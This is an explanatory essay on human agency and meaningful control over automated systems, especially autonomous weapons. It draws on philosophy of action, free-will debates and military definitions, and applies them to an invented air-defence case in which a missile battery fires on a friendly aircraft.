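# Human agency and control over machines: intention, free will, law and practice

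## What agency and control mean, and an example to test them on

Philosophers, lawyers, engineers and soldiers use the terms "human agency" and "human control" to discuss what part people play in what machines do. The question tends to come up after a machine has done something, such as brake a car, turn down a loan or fire a missile. A person was at a console or had signed an approval form, and someone wants to know whether that person was in control.

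People can agree on all the facts of such a case and still answer differently. An engineer may say yes because the stop button worked. A colleague of the operator may say no because nobody on that shift had ever pressed it, and anyone who did would have had to spend a week justifying the decision. They disagree about what a person must do, or be able to do, before a machine's action counts as hers or as under her control.

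### Agency, autonomy, control and responsibility

Someone or something has agency if it does things, and doesn't only have things happen to it. A man who runs down the stairs is doing something, while tripping on them is something that happens to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense of the word, in which anything that has an effect on something else acts on it, as acid acts on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the performance of intentional actions. The broad sense is of little help here because it makes the missile, the radar and the weather all agents, regardless of who, if anyone, is at the console.

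There is also a middle position. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, treat agency as something that comes in degrees and along several dimensions. They list seven capacities:

1. representing one's surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours open to one
2. having goals
3. attaching expected values to the available behaviours
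4. choosing among them
5. planning and keeping track of the plan
6. learning when an outcome does not match the expectation
7. doing all of this more or less without outside control

A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any agency. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room has some, and Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, as long as everyone remembers how limited an agent it is. On their scheme, a weapon that tracks and classifies objects could also be an agent to some degree, but knowing that would not be enough to establish what the person beside it was doing.

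The word "autonomy" has two quite different uses. In a person it means self-government, which takes more than acting intentionally. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing to be rid of the craving acts intentionally, but something other than his considered view of his life seems to control what he does. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. Michael Bratman instead explains self-government through a person's lasting policies about which desires to count as reasons.

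For a machine, by contrast, autonomy is only the ability to operate without human supervision. *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch's early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines it this way. A machine can be highly autonomous in this sense without having any view of its own life, so "the system acted autonomously" means that nobody intervened.

People control a machine, in the sense used here, when what it does depends on them in the right way. Dependence alone is not enough, since a pedestrian who makes a driverless car brake by stepping off the kerb does not control the car. At a minimum, the machine's behaviour should depend on what someone wants or judges, and the accounts compared below disagree about what else is needed. Control can be partial, as when a lift passenger controls the floor but not the speed. A person can also exercise control in advance, as someone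 who sets an alarm clock controls when it rings even though she is asleep at the time.

Chai and Railton observe that machine autonomy reduces human control. Their example is the driverless vehicle, which has to avoid an accident in a split second and has no time to consult anyone. People plainly lose control of the function they hand over, but it is less clear that they lose control of the result they care about. A driver with anti-lock brakes gives up control of the pressure on each wheel and gains control of where the car goes. A question about how much control someone had therefore needs to specify what the control was over.

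Finally, responsibility means being the one who should answer for something, whether by taking blame, paying for the damage or explaining what went wrong. People easily confuse these four ideas, and short cases show why they should keep them separate.

- A driver steers into a parked car to avoid a child. She acts intentionally and controls her car throughout, and few people would blame her.
- A warehouse manager is asleep at home when a forklift driver, whom she hired and trained badly, brings down a shelf. She controls nothing at that moment, and she is responsible.
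- A driver on black ice turns the wheel and pumps the brake. He is acting, and the car goes where it goes.
- A driving instructor with a second brake pedal sits still while the pupil parks. He has control of a kind and does not use it. Whether his sitting still is also something he does is a harder question, and it comes up again whenever a person's whole job is to be ready to say stop.

So finding that someone must answer for an accident does not show that she was in control, and even if she was, she may not be to blame. Machines also raise the worry of a responsibility gap, a harm that it seems someone should answer for although no one meets the conditions for doing so.

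### In, on and off the loop

Military writers sort weapons by where the human stands in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding on it and firing. Human Rights Watch set out three categories in 2012. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does so without human input. Many people now call this last category "off the loop", and DiNapoli (2026) treats the two phrases as equivalent in *The End of the Loop*. He also says such phrases appeal because they express in simplified form how human activity relates to a process that is becoming more automatic.

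The United States has its own names for much the same categories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023, distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), human-supervised ones (on the loop) and lethal autonomous weapon systems (out of the loop). The categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and have little to do with technical sophistication.

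Surprisingly, a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person picked the target, even though the missile then guides itself. With an out-of-the-loop weapon, the person who activates it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a report on a Geneva conference that ended without binding rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update to the American wording within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely mix up the categories.

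A commentary in War on the Rocks makes a more basic objection to the word "loop". It argues that the word falsely implies continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that the human judgment that matters comes before anyone deploys the weapon. The Pentagon's directive is broadly consistent with this view. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service says means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

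This argument has some merit, since nobody controls an artillery shell in flight either. But a judgment made a week earlier can only cover kinds of targets and situations, not whether a particular dot on the screen is a missile.

Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, has nearly the opposite complaint. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she argues that the great deal of attention paid to the last stage before firing draws attention away from earlier stages, such as data preparation. She adds that the person whom the rules place at that last stage may be "ornamental", a word she takes from legal scholars.

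This is the problem of nominal control, in which a human has a formal role but lacks the time, information or ability to affect the outcome. In 2012 Human Rights Watch already counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, because it judged the supervision too limited to make a difference. Bode gives the example of air defence, where operators may have only seconds to authorise the use of force. In her view, this rules out any critical assessment of the target.

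The time a person has to act can't by itself settle whether she is in control, though. A driver who brakes for a child has about one second, yet she is clearly in control, because she can see that it is a child. Whether a few seconds are enough depends on what the person has to find out in that time. An operator who has to radio another unit to learn what she is looking at may need minutes.

The phrase "affect the outcome" is also ambiguous. An operator with a working stop button can always affect the outcome in the sense that pressing the button will keep the weapon from firing. But she may still be unable to make the outcome right, because she can't tell from what is in front of her when she should press it. Nominal control is rare if affecting the outcome only means being able to change it, but it is common, in many offices as well as in bunkers, if it means being able to make the outcome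 right.

Offices use decision-support systems, software that sorts, predicts or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode distinguishes three uses. Descriptive software collects and presents data, predictive software finds patterns and estimates what is likely to happen, and prescriptive software advises on a course of action. For example, a lender's program might list an applicant's debts, estimate the chance of default, or recommend refusing the loan. Each use formally keeps a human in the loop, but how much that person has left to decide varies enormously. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce it further.

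Diplomats and campaigners in the debate on autonomous weapons settled on the phrase "meaningful human control". Unlike nominal control, meaningful control requires more than a person's formal presence and must be good enough to ground responsibility. The phrase doesn't specify what meets that requirement.

### The officer and the battery

The following case is invented. No such incident took place, and the details are chosen to be simple.

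An officer supervises an air-defence battery, a group of missile launchers with a radar, that is running in automatic mode. A moving object appears on her screen as a track, the software labels it an incoming missile, and she has 15 seconds to veto the launch. She has been trained to trust the label. She watches the countdown and does nothing, and the battery fires an interceptor at what turns out to be a friendly aircraft.

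In a variant of the case, the battery fires only if she presses "confirm". The label, the 15 seconds and the training are the same. She presses it, the interceptor fires, and the track turns out to be a friendly aircraft.

In the first version the officer is on the loop. In the variant she is in the loop, at least by Human Rights Watch's wording, because the weapon fires only on her command. This is a little less certain under the American wording, which refers to targets "selected by a human operator", because a person who confirms the software's choice may not have selected anything. The two versions are otherwise the same, including what she knows and what happens to the aircraft. Anyone who judges them, whether alike or differently, therefore has to explain what, if anything, pressing the button adds.

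The case also leaves out whether the officer had another way of checking the track, such as a radio call or a signal from the aircraft, how often the label had been wrong before, and whether she switched on automatic mode herself or found it on when her shift began. It doesn't identify who decided on 15 seconds or who wrote the training course, or explain what happens to officers who veto and turn out to be mistaken. An investigator could not pursue all of these questions equally, and which she pursues first will depend on what she thinks agency is. There are four main views.

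- Intention-based accounts hold that agency consists in doing things intentionally, for reasons. An investigator who accepts one will ask what the officer was doing on purpose during those 15 seconds, and whether "firing on that track" is a true description of it.
- Free-will accounts hold that agency of the kind that matters requires the control needed for moral responsibility. Here the question is whether the officer was able to respond to a good reason for stopping the interceptor, if one had reached her.
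- The law works with tests and not with a single theory of agency, and it needs an answer whether or not philosophers have one. A court or tribunal will want to know whose act the firing was, and whether the officer took a real part in the decision or only lent it her name.
- Practice-based accounts hold that agency is formed and recognised within practices, which are organised, learned and recurring activities with their own skills, tools, rules and expectations. The question becomes how the drills, the console and the habits of her unit had shaped what she was able to notice and do. Some who take this line, Bode among them, speak of distributed agency: what gets done is the work of people and machines together and cannot be divided into separate contributions. They would ask how the officer and the software came to produce the shot between them, and they would not expect to find a portion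 of it that was hers alone.

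## Agency as acting on an intention

A naval officer presses a button, firing a torpedo that sinks the battleship Bismarck. If he meant to sink an enemy ship but mistook this one for the Tirpitz, sinking the Bismarck is still something he did, although he did it by mistake. He also sank the Bismarck if he thought the button would ring for a steward to bring him tea. But if a wave threw him against the button, nobody would count him as the agent, even though the button went down and the ship sank as before.

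The examples come from "Agency" (1971), a paper the American philosopher Donald Davidson collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (second edition 2001). They make a strong case for the view that agency consists in doing things intentionally. The effects are the same in all three versions, so they can't explain why the officer is the agent in only the first two. The difference is that he isn't doing anything on purpose when the wave throws him in the third. Grammar can't identify agency either, because "he coughed" is grammatical whether he was ill or giving a signal.

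The view also accounts for mistakes, which can look like counterexamples. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, except by pretending to, but misreading it is still a way of reading it, and the reading is intentional.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The modern discussion starts with the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). She proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for a reason for acting. A man who jumps at a bang can name the cause of his jump but not a reason for it. A man who is asked "Why are you standing on my hose?" and replies that he had no idea he was standing on it denies that the question applies. If he replies "No particular reason", he accepts that it applies, even though his answer is uninformative. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach "strikingly social", since it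 begins with what one person can ask another.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because the water is poisoned, poisoning the people inside. Asked why he is moving his arm, he says he is pumping, and asked why he is pumping, he says he is refilling the supply. Each answer is a broader description of the same action. An action is therefore intentional only "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and in doing so unintentionally strikes his father.

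*Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching text from God and the Good Life, says that judging responsibility requires asking whether the person knew, or should have known, that the damning description was true of what he was doing. But knowing this does not make the action intentional under that description. Anscombe considered a pumper who notices the poison and carries on because pumping is his job and he wants his pay. By her test, he does not poison the household intentionally. That hardly excuses him, and the case is also relevant when someone defends pressing "confirm" by saying it was simply her job.

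People also know their intentional actions in a special way, which Anscombe called practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), summarise it in three conditions: the person knows that she is doing the thing, knows it without observing herself, and can explain why she is doing it without observation. An air-defence commander who learns from a display that his battery has just fired knows it as a spectator would. Davidson thought Anscombe's requirement too strict. A man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is coming through. Davidson required only that the man know what he was doing under some description, such as trying to make ten copies.

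### Reasons as causes

Davidson's larger disagreement with Anscombe and her followers was about how reasons explain actions. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), he held that someone who acts for a reason has an attitude in favour of actions of some kind (a desire, a sense of duty, even a passing whim) and believes that her action is of that kind. He claimed that the attitude and belief together cause the action.

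Davidson's main argument starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A driver approaching a turn has a reason to raise his arm, which is to signal, but he may raise it to wave to a friend instead. If he raised it *because* he wanted to signal, something must make that true, and Davidson saw no candidate except causation. Critics objected that causation requires laws, and that no law predicts how everyone who receives a threat will behave. Davidson replied that anyone can see that a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows.

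The officer's training and the label on her screen gave her a reason not to veto the launch, and she did not veto it. An investigator who has established only these two facts does not yet know whether that was why she didn't.

Eight years later, Davidson gave his criterion of agency: a person is the agent of an event if what he did was intentional under some description. If a man deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it holds tea, he spills the coffee unintentionally, but spilling it is still his action because he meant to empty the cup. If a neighbour jogs his hand and makes him spill it, the spill is not his action. The agent of an event is therefore its agent however the event is described, even if he acted intentionally only under some descriptions.

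### Plans that settle later conduct

Davidson at first treated intending as little more than acting for a reason. By 1978 he had concluded that intending is a state distinct from acting, since someone can intend to build a squirrel house without ever starting to build it.

Michael Bratman made this forward-looking state central in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). A woman who decides on Monday to fly to Oslo on Friday treats the matter as settled. She stops weighing it up, turns down a dinner at home for that evening, and begins working out how to get to the airport. She will reopen the question if something important changes, but not every time it crosses her mind. Her plan is also partial, and she fills in the rest as Friday approaches. (The anthropologist Lucy Suchman has argued that plans steer conduct much less than this suggests.)

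This means the intention-based account can also apply to machines that act when nobody is attending to them. A commander who puts a battery in automatic mode has decided in advance that it will shoot at whatever meets certain criteria. Unlike the traveller who hears about a storm over Oslo, the software will not reconsider on grounds that nobody built into it. Someone else has to do that, which is presumably why the officer has a veto.

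### From the finger to the pilot

In the variant of the battery case, the officer moves her finger, presses the key and launches a missile. If the friendly aircraft has a pilot and he dies, she also kills him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we can stretch the description of an action to include its results. In his example, Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who dies of a heart attack. We can describe what Peter did as only a movement, or extend the description to include Paul's death.

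Davidson argued that a queen who kills the king by moving her hand and so pouring poison into his ear performs only one action, however widely it is described. If killing him were a second action, she could perform it only by moving her hand, but that movement was already enough to kill him and left her nothing more to do. As Davidson put it, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature."

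This has the odd result that the officer has finished killing the pilot while the pilot is still flying. Davidson returned to this timing problem more than once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the rival view that the wider actions are distinct actions that the movement generates. The officer is the agent on either view, so this section doesn't need to settle the dispute.

To be the agent of a consequence, a person needs to have intended only the initial action, not the consequence. A man who flips a switch to light a room, and so alerts a prowler he didn't know was there, has still alerted the prowler. The accordion effect extends an action to its consequences only if the person intended to do something, which is why the man thrown by the wave didn't sink the Bismarck.

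Agency is harder to attribute when another person acts in between. Causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Davidson imagined that Jones intentionally gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. Jones did not shoot Clifford, and people may hesitate to say that Jones killed him, but Davidson thought one could still hold that Jones caused the death.

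Feinberg was stricter about which sentences count. He required a specific verb such as "kill", and would not have counted "caused his death". Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, explains that Feinberg was working backwards, from ordinary verbs of action to the causal claims implicit in them, to show that those verbs ascribe responsibility. "Caused his death" already states its causal claim explicitly. An investigator may need different evidence for "she shot it down" than for "she caused it to be shot down".

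### When software chooses between the key and the missile

If software comes between the key and the missile, a person starts the battery and the program picks the track. Is the program then like the queen's poison or like Smith?

On Davidson's account, software is like the poison, at least in any system of a familiar kind. When people say that a ball broke a window, they mean that its motion did, and "the software shot down the aircraft" is a similar shorthand. By the accordion effect, whoever switched the software on shot down the aircraft. A system needs more than the ability to find means to a goal to be like Smith. The systems Chai and Railton describe are a little more like him, because people give them a goal and some limits and they find the means themselves, as a driverless taxi does. But Smith, not Jones, shot Clifford because Smith had his own reasons for firing and could have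 declined. A program that compares a radar return with a threshold has no reasons of its own to set against the commander's. Davidson's essays do not settle what to say about a machine that had such reasons.

So under the accordion effect, an outcome produced through software can still count as something a person did, but the software changes the descriptions under which that person can act intentionally. A gunner who aims by eye can intend to fire at a particular object he sees, whereas the commander of an automatic battery can intend only that it fire at whatever it classes as a missile, and he finds out later which object that was.

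The commander's intention is general, which is not a defect in itself. Davidson pointed out that someone who wants to turn on the light never wants one particular flick of the switch, since countless others would have done as well. But the person at the switch settles the particulars by acting, while the commander has left them to the software, so he has to look into it if someone asks why the battery fired at one track and not the one beside it.

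Zhang and Varshney see a loss of agency when, for example, an artist who used an AI tool for part of a drawing can explain the shading only by saying that the tool did it. Working with other people can have the same effect, but Zhang and Varshney think people can make up for it. A sailor hauling on a rope may not know the ship's course, but he can refer the question to the captain, who does. In their view, nobody can defer to an AI system in this way because it does not understand a shared purpose.

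They are right that "the software labelled it a missile" doesn't explain why anyone wanted to shoot. But the officer can pass that question to the people who chose the criteria instead of deferring to the software. If they have a good answer, she is in much the same position as the sailor. If they took the criteria from a manufacturer without examining them, she may have no one to ask.

### Difficulties, and how far the replies go

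Davidson himself raised the most famous problem for his theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief caused the movement they would have justified, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The same could happen to a tired officer who wants an alarm to be over, and is so appalled at how much she wants it that her finger twitches onto "confirm".

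The obvious repair is to require that the reasons cause the action in the right way. David Armstrong suggested that the chain of events should roughly match the one the person had in mind. That rules out the case of a gunman whose shot misses widely but starts a stampede of wild pigs that tramples his victim. It doesn't help with the climber, because the chain goes wrong inside him, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way.

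Harry Frankfurt proposed a different solution in 1978. He argued that a movement counts as someone's action because she guides it while it is happening. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with her speed and touch nothing, but the car is still under her guidance if she is ready and able to intervene. The climber, by contrast, is not guiding the movement. This helps, but the account now depends on the meaning of "guides" much as earlier accounts depended on the meaning of "intentionally".

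A second objection is that if a desire and a belief cause a movement, the person seems to be only the place where this happens, not an agent. A. I. Melden wrote that someone confronting such causes would be "a helpless victim" of them. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause needs an agent to bring it about. Some causes are states of the person, and when those states are her reasons, what they cause is her free and intentional action. He also rejected the view that the agent herself, rather than any event in her, causes the action. Either her causing it is a further event, which also needs explaining, or it isn't, and saying "she caused it" only repeats that she did it.

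J. David Velleman objected in 1992 that desires and beliefs can cause a person's behaviour while the person seems to have no part in it. He described a man who meets an old friend to patch up a quarrel, loses his temper and ends the friendship. The man later realises that old grievances had moved him to do it without his having decided to. Cases like this suggest that acting for reasons can involve more or less agency. An officer trained for months to press the key whenever the label turns red acts for a reason, because she wants to follow procedure and believes this is the procedure, but it may be a very limited form of agency.

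Davidson's account of acting for a reason has to cover drill and habit, since people do most things without deliberating. He held that a person need not have reasoned her way to an action, as long as she had attitudes from which she could have done so, given the time, and those attitudes caused the action. A driver who signals at a turn, for example, needs no more thought than noticing the turn. This covers much skilled behaviour, but people can easily supply reasons afterwards for what they did out of habit, and those reasons are hard to check. Davidson conceded that people can be wrong about their own reasons, especially when they had two and only one is flattering.

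Some philosophers object to taking intentional action as the model of agency. Elisabeth Pacherie, in *Agency* (2026), says that this makes simpler forms of agency hard to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a reading of the Daode Jing, the Chinese classic, on which the highest human agency is in some sense beyond reason. On this reading, a master who no longer needs reasons would be a better agent than a novice who has a reason for every move.

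Omissions are the hardest of these problems for anyone judging the battery case. Davidson counted intentional omissions as actions, and he stretched "bodily movement" to include standing fast. But a person who stands fast and a person who is frozen to the spot look alike. At least four different things could have happened in the officer's 15 seconds:

- She looked at the track, took it for a missile and let the countdown run.
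- She suspected a mistake and was still trying to decide when the time ran out.
- She panicked and could not move.
- She was looking at another screen and never saw the countdown.

She let the battery fire intentionally only in the first case. In the second, she intentionally tried to work out what the track was, but letting the battery fire was not part of that. In the third, she did nothing, at least during the countdown, and in the fourth, whatever she was doing had no connection with the launch.

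### Wood on extending the will

Nathan Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends the view that someone can act through a weapon that is off the loop. He argues that what people set beforehand is what counts. They can limit the hardware, since a machine with one grenade can't bring down a tall building. They can also limit the time and place, choose which sensors must agree before the weapon fires, and load a list of markings it must not strike.

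Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night, when farmers aren't working. If he wants every armoured vehicle in a grid square destroyed, and the weapon destroys them, it has carried out his will. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon executes them. In Wood's view, the policy loop is the one that matters for meaningful control.

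He calls such a weapon a will-extending system. With a will-offloading system, people hand over the judgment itself. His main example is decision-support software that recommends targets. Because the recommendation arrives before the analyst has formed a view, it tends to shape her thinking, and once she trusts the software more than herself, she defers to it. On this view, a person who approves every strike may have less control than one who carefully sets the weapon's limits and then leaves it to operate alone.

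That is a useful corrective to counting buttons, and it fits Bratman's idea that a plan can settle conduct in advance. Wood also states the limits of his argument. He assumes that the people involved act in good faith, excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, and calls his account of the distinction only "a brief first look".

The argument itself has weaker points. Whether a system extends the will or takes it over depends on who is using it and how, which Wood partly accepts when he says that not all decision-support software is will-offloading. The battery may extend the will of the commander who set its criteria while the officer at the console offloads hers onto its label. The commander can also offload his will by accepting the factory settings, since his only part in setting the parameters is then to leave them unchanged.

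The argument is least convincing about mistakes, which are the usual subject of investigations. The commander wanted to destroy missiles, but the battery destroyed a friendly aircraft, which was not an extension of his will. Wood replies that a soldier who throws a grenade into a building still controls the grenade, although he knows it may hit a civilian, because controlling a weapon does not require controlling every outcome. That distinction is fair, but Wood also says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and merely uses it with gross negligence. Elsewhere he requires that the user be able to foresee reasonably well what the weapon will do, and it is hard to see how the man firing blindly could meet that condition.

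The commander intended only the shots that went as planned. He is connected to the shooting of the friendly aircraft by the accordion effect, which lets us describe an act so that it includes its consequences, and by whatever he knew about the risk.

### The officer, and the commander who chose automatic mode

The officer who pressed "confirm" is the clearest case. She pressed the key intentionally, and she intentionally fired at a track she took to be a missile. Shooting down the aircraft was therefore her action, though an unintentional one, just as sinking the Bismarck was the action of the man who thought he was sinking the Tirpitz. It would still have been her action if she had thought the key only acknowledged a message, as in the case of the cup of tea, but not if her finger had slipped. None of this shows that she could have known better, so it doesn't settle whether she was in control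 in any fuller sense or deserves blame.

If the officer who did not veto judged the track to be a missile and let the countdown run for that reason, she intentionally let the battery fire, but it does not follow that she fired it. Under Davidson's accordion effect, the launch counts as her action only if something she did caused it, and the battery would have launched even with nobody at the console. If she froze or was still deciding, the launch was not her action at all, whatever her superiors may think she should have done.

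The commander who chose automatic mode did act, perhaps hours earlier. He intentionally set the battery to fire at whatever it classed as a missile. In the version without a "confirm" key, the accordion effect extends his action from the order, through the software, to the aircraft. He shot it down, though again unintentionally, even if he was asleep at the time. The same applies to the officer if she switched the mode on herself. If she has to press "confirm", her intentional act comes between the commander's order and the launch, and he looks more like Jones: he may have helped to cause the loss of the aircraft, but she fired the missile. Pressing the key therefore changes who shot down the aircraft, even though the officer knows no more in one version than in the other.

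An investigator needs evidence of what each person was doing on purpose before reaching any of these verdicts. The investigator should question the officer soon, before she has heard other people's explanations, and compare her answers with the console records. A half-finished radio call or a hand moving towards the veto suggests that she was still deciding. The investigator should also find out what she believed the key did and whether she had ever vetoed a launch.

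Anscombe's further test is that someone who does one thing to bring about another can't keep that intention while accepting that the second won't happen. If the officer held still to protect the base, learning that the track was no threat should have made her stop holding still. If no news would have changed what she did, that probably wasn't her reason.

The useful documents for judging the commander's intention are older ones: the order to switch to automatic, records of the settings and who chose them, and any earlier reports of wrong labels. They should show whether he chose the criteria for a purpose he could state or whether they were already set in the machine.

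## Free-will accounts and meaningful human control

A heroin addict crosses town, haggles with a dealer and injects the heroin he buys. He does all of this on purpose and can say why, so on Davidson's account he is the agent of every step. Many people would still hesitate to blame him as much as someone who tried the drug on a whim, because they doubt that he was in control. Similarly, a hypnotised man may open a window intentionally and explain that the room was stuffy, although he did it because of the hypnotist's suggestion.

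Philosophers who hold free-will accounts conclude that intention is not enough for responsibility. They have long disagreed about what further control is needed, and one of their answers now underlies an influential theory of meaningful human control over machines.

### The ability to do otherwise

One traditional explanation is that the addict and the hypnotised man could not have done otherwise. On this view, a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have avoided doing it. Philosophers call this the principle of alternate possibilities.

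The principle threatens far more than addicts if determinism is true, that is, if the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The lecture handouts in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* set out the classic argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If determinism is true, earlier causes necessitate every human action.
2. If earlier causes necessitate an action, the person could not have acted otherwise.
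3. Someone has free will only if she could have acted otherwise.
4. Determinism is true.
5. So no one has free will.

Hard determinists accept the whole argument. Libertarians (not in the political sense) reject the fourth step. Both are incompatibilists, who think that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Compatibilists think it can, and usually reject the second or third step.

Incompatibilists hold that people cannot have free will if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that nobody has any say in what happened before she was born or in the laws of nature. If determinism is true, what she does today follows from those two things, so she has no say in that either. Robert Kane, a libertarian, held that a free person must be an ultimate source of her own purposes. He looked for this in decisions where someone is torn. In one of his examples, a businesswoman sees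 an assault on her way to an important meeting. She has strong reasons both to stop and to go on, and nothing settles beforehand which she will do. Whichever she does, she does for reasons of her own. Derk Pereboom agrees that determinism would rule out the kind of responsibility that makes people deserve blame, but he doubts that chance events in the brain would restore it.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes libertarians as believing in a "contra-causal" power that only humans have. This description does not fit Kane, a libertarian who tried to do without any such power.

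### Frankfurt's counterexample

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle of alternate possibilities is false. He observed that in the usual examples, such as hypnotic suggestion, the same thing makes a person act and leaves her no alternative. One has to separate the two to see which excuses her.

Frankfurt therefore imagined that Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. He considered several kinds of Jones:

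- A stubborn Jones ignores the threat, as he ignores everything once he has made up his mind. He is responsible, but the threat never took away his alternatives, so he is no counterexample.
- A terrified Jones forgets his earlier decision and acts only out of fear. He is not responsible for the action.
- A reasonable Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts solely on the decision he had already made. Frankfurt judged him as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

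The reasonable Jones seems to be a counterexample, but a critic can reply that he could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty. So Frankfurt introduced Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide otherwise, he will make Jones decide and act as Black wishes, by a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of his brain. Anyone who thinks these methods would leave Jones an alternative may substitute one that would not.

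Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones has no alternative, but everything happens just as it would if Black were not there. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would be without Black, because the lack of an alternative excuses a person only if it helps to explain what they did.

In a Frankfurt-style version of the battery case, the "confirm" key works, but the battery will fire anyway at the end of the countdown if the officer has not pressed it. She doesn't know this, and she presses the key because she believes the track is a missile. If Frankfurt is right, the fact that the battery would have fired anyway does not excuse her.

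### The flicker of freedom, and a harder objection

Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide the other way. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, a course text, explains how many philosophers have built a reply on this. They argue that Jones had a slight alternative, which they call a flicker of freedom, because whether to give the sign was up to him.

This alternative is a very slight one. In Frankfurt's own version, the sign is a twitch of the face, which is an involuntary movement and not an action. Even if Jones could have twitched, it is hard to see how that would make him responsible for a deliberate action. The philosopher John Martin Fischer has raised this objection to the reply.

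David Widerker and Robert Kane raised a more serious objection. If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then something earlier determines his decision, and no incompatibilist will agree that he is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can still decide the other way after giving the sign. *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998) offers a new example that doesn't rely on a sign. In it, a process already under way in the man's brain will produce the decision at a certain moment unless he reaches it by himself at that same moment.

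Some compatibilists are also unconvinced by Frankfurt's strategy. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, written by a compatibilist, calls it a bad strategy that should not change anyone's mind. It is natural to suspect that Black, who never intervenes, has not yet taken anything away from Jones.

So the dispute over alternatives remains open. Even if Frankfurt is right about alternatives, determinism may threaten responsibility in some other way, as Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982). But Frankfurt's more modest observation, that an excuse should cite something that actually moved the person, is hard to deny, and Fischer later built a theory on it.

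### Desires a person stands behind

Frankfurt's positive account builds on his 1971 idea that persons have second-order volitions, which are desires about which of their desires should move them. In his teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in moving her to act.

An unwilling addict, like the smoker who wishes to be rid of his craving, is moved by the desire anyway, so his will is not free. Frankfurt calls someone a wanton if he has no view about which of his desires should move him. A willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. He could not resist it either, but Frankfurt thought he could be responsible for taking the drug because he also wants the craving to move him. Greenspan notes that the account therefore complements the 1969 argument.

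Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, and that nothing about them makes them especially representative of what the person really wants. Someone could also implant them. For example, a training course might teach an officer both to trust a label and to take pride in trusting it. She would then wholeheartedly endorse her own reflex, but we would still want to know how she came to endorse it.

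### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered both problems in their 1998 book, also called *Responsibility and Control*. They began by distinguishing two kinds of control. A learner, Sally, steers a car to the right. If she could also have steered it to the left, she has regulative control, which includes the power to do otherwise. Suppose instead that the car has dual controls, and her instructor would have turned it to the right if she had shown any sign of going elsewhere. She turns right herself, so he doesn't intervene. She lacks regulative control, but she has guidance control, because her own steering takes the car to the right. Fischer and Ravizza held that responsibility requires only guidance control.

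Guidance control has two conditions. The action must come from a mechanism that is moderately responsive to reasons, and the mechanism must be the agent's own. A "mechanism" here is the way the action came about, such as deliberation, habit or an irresistible craving.

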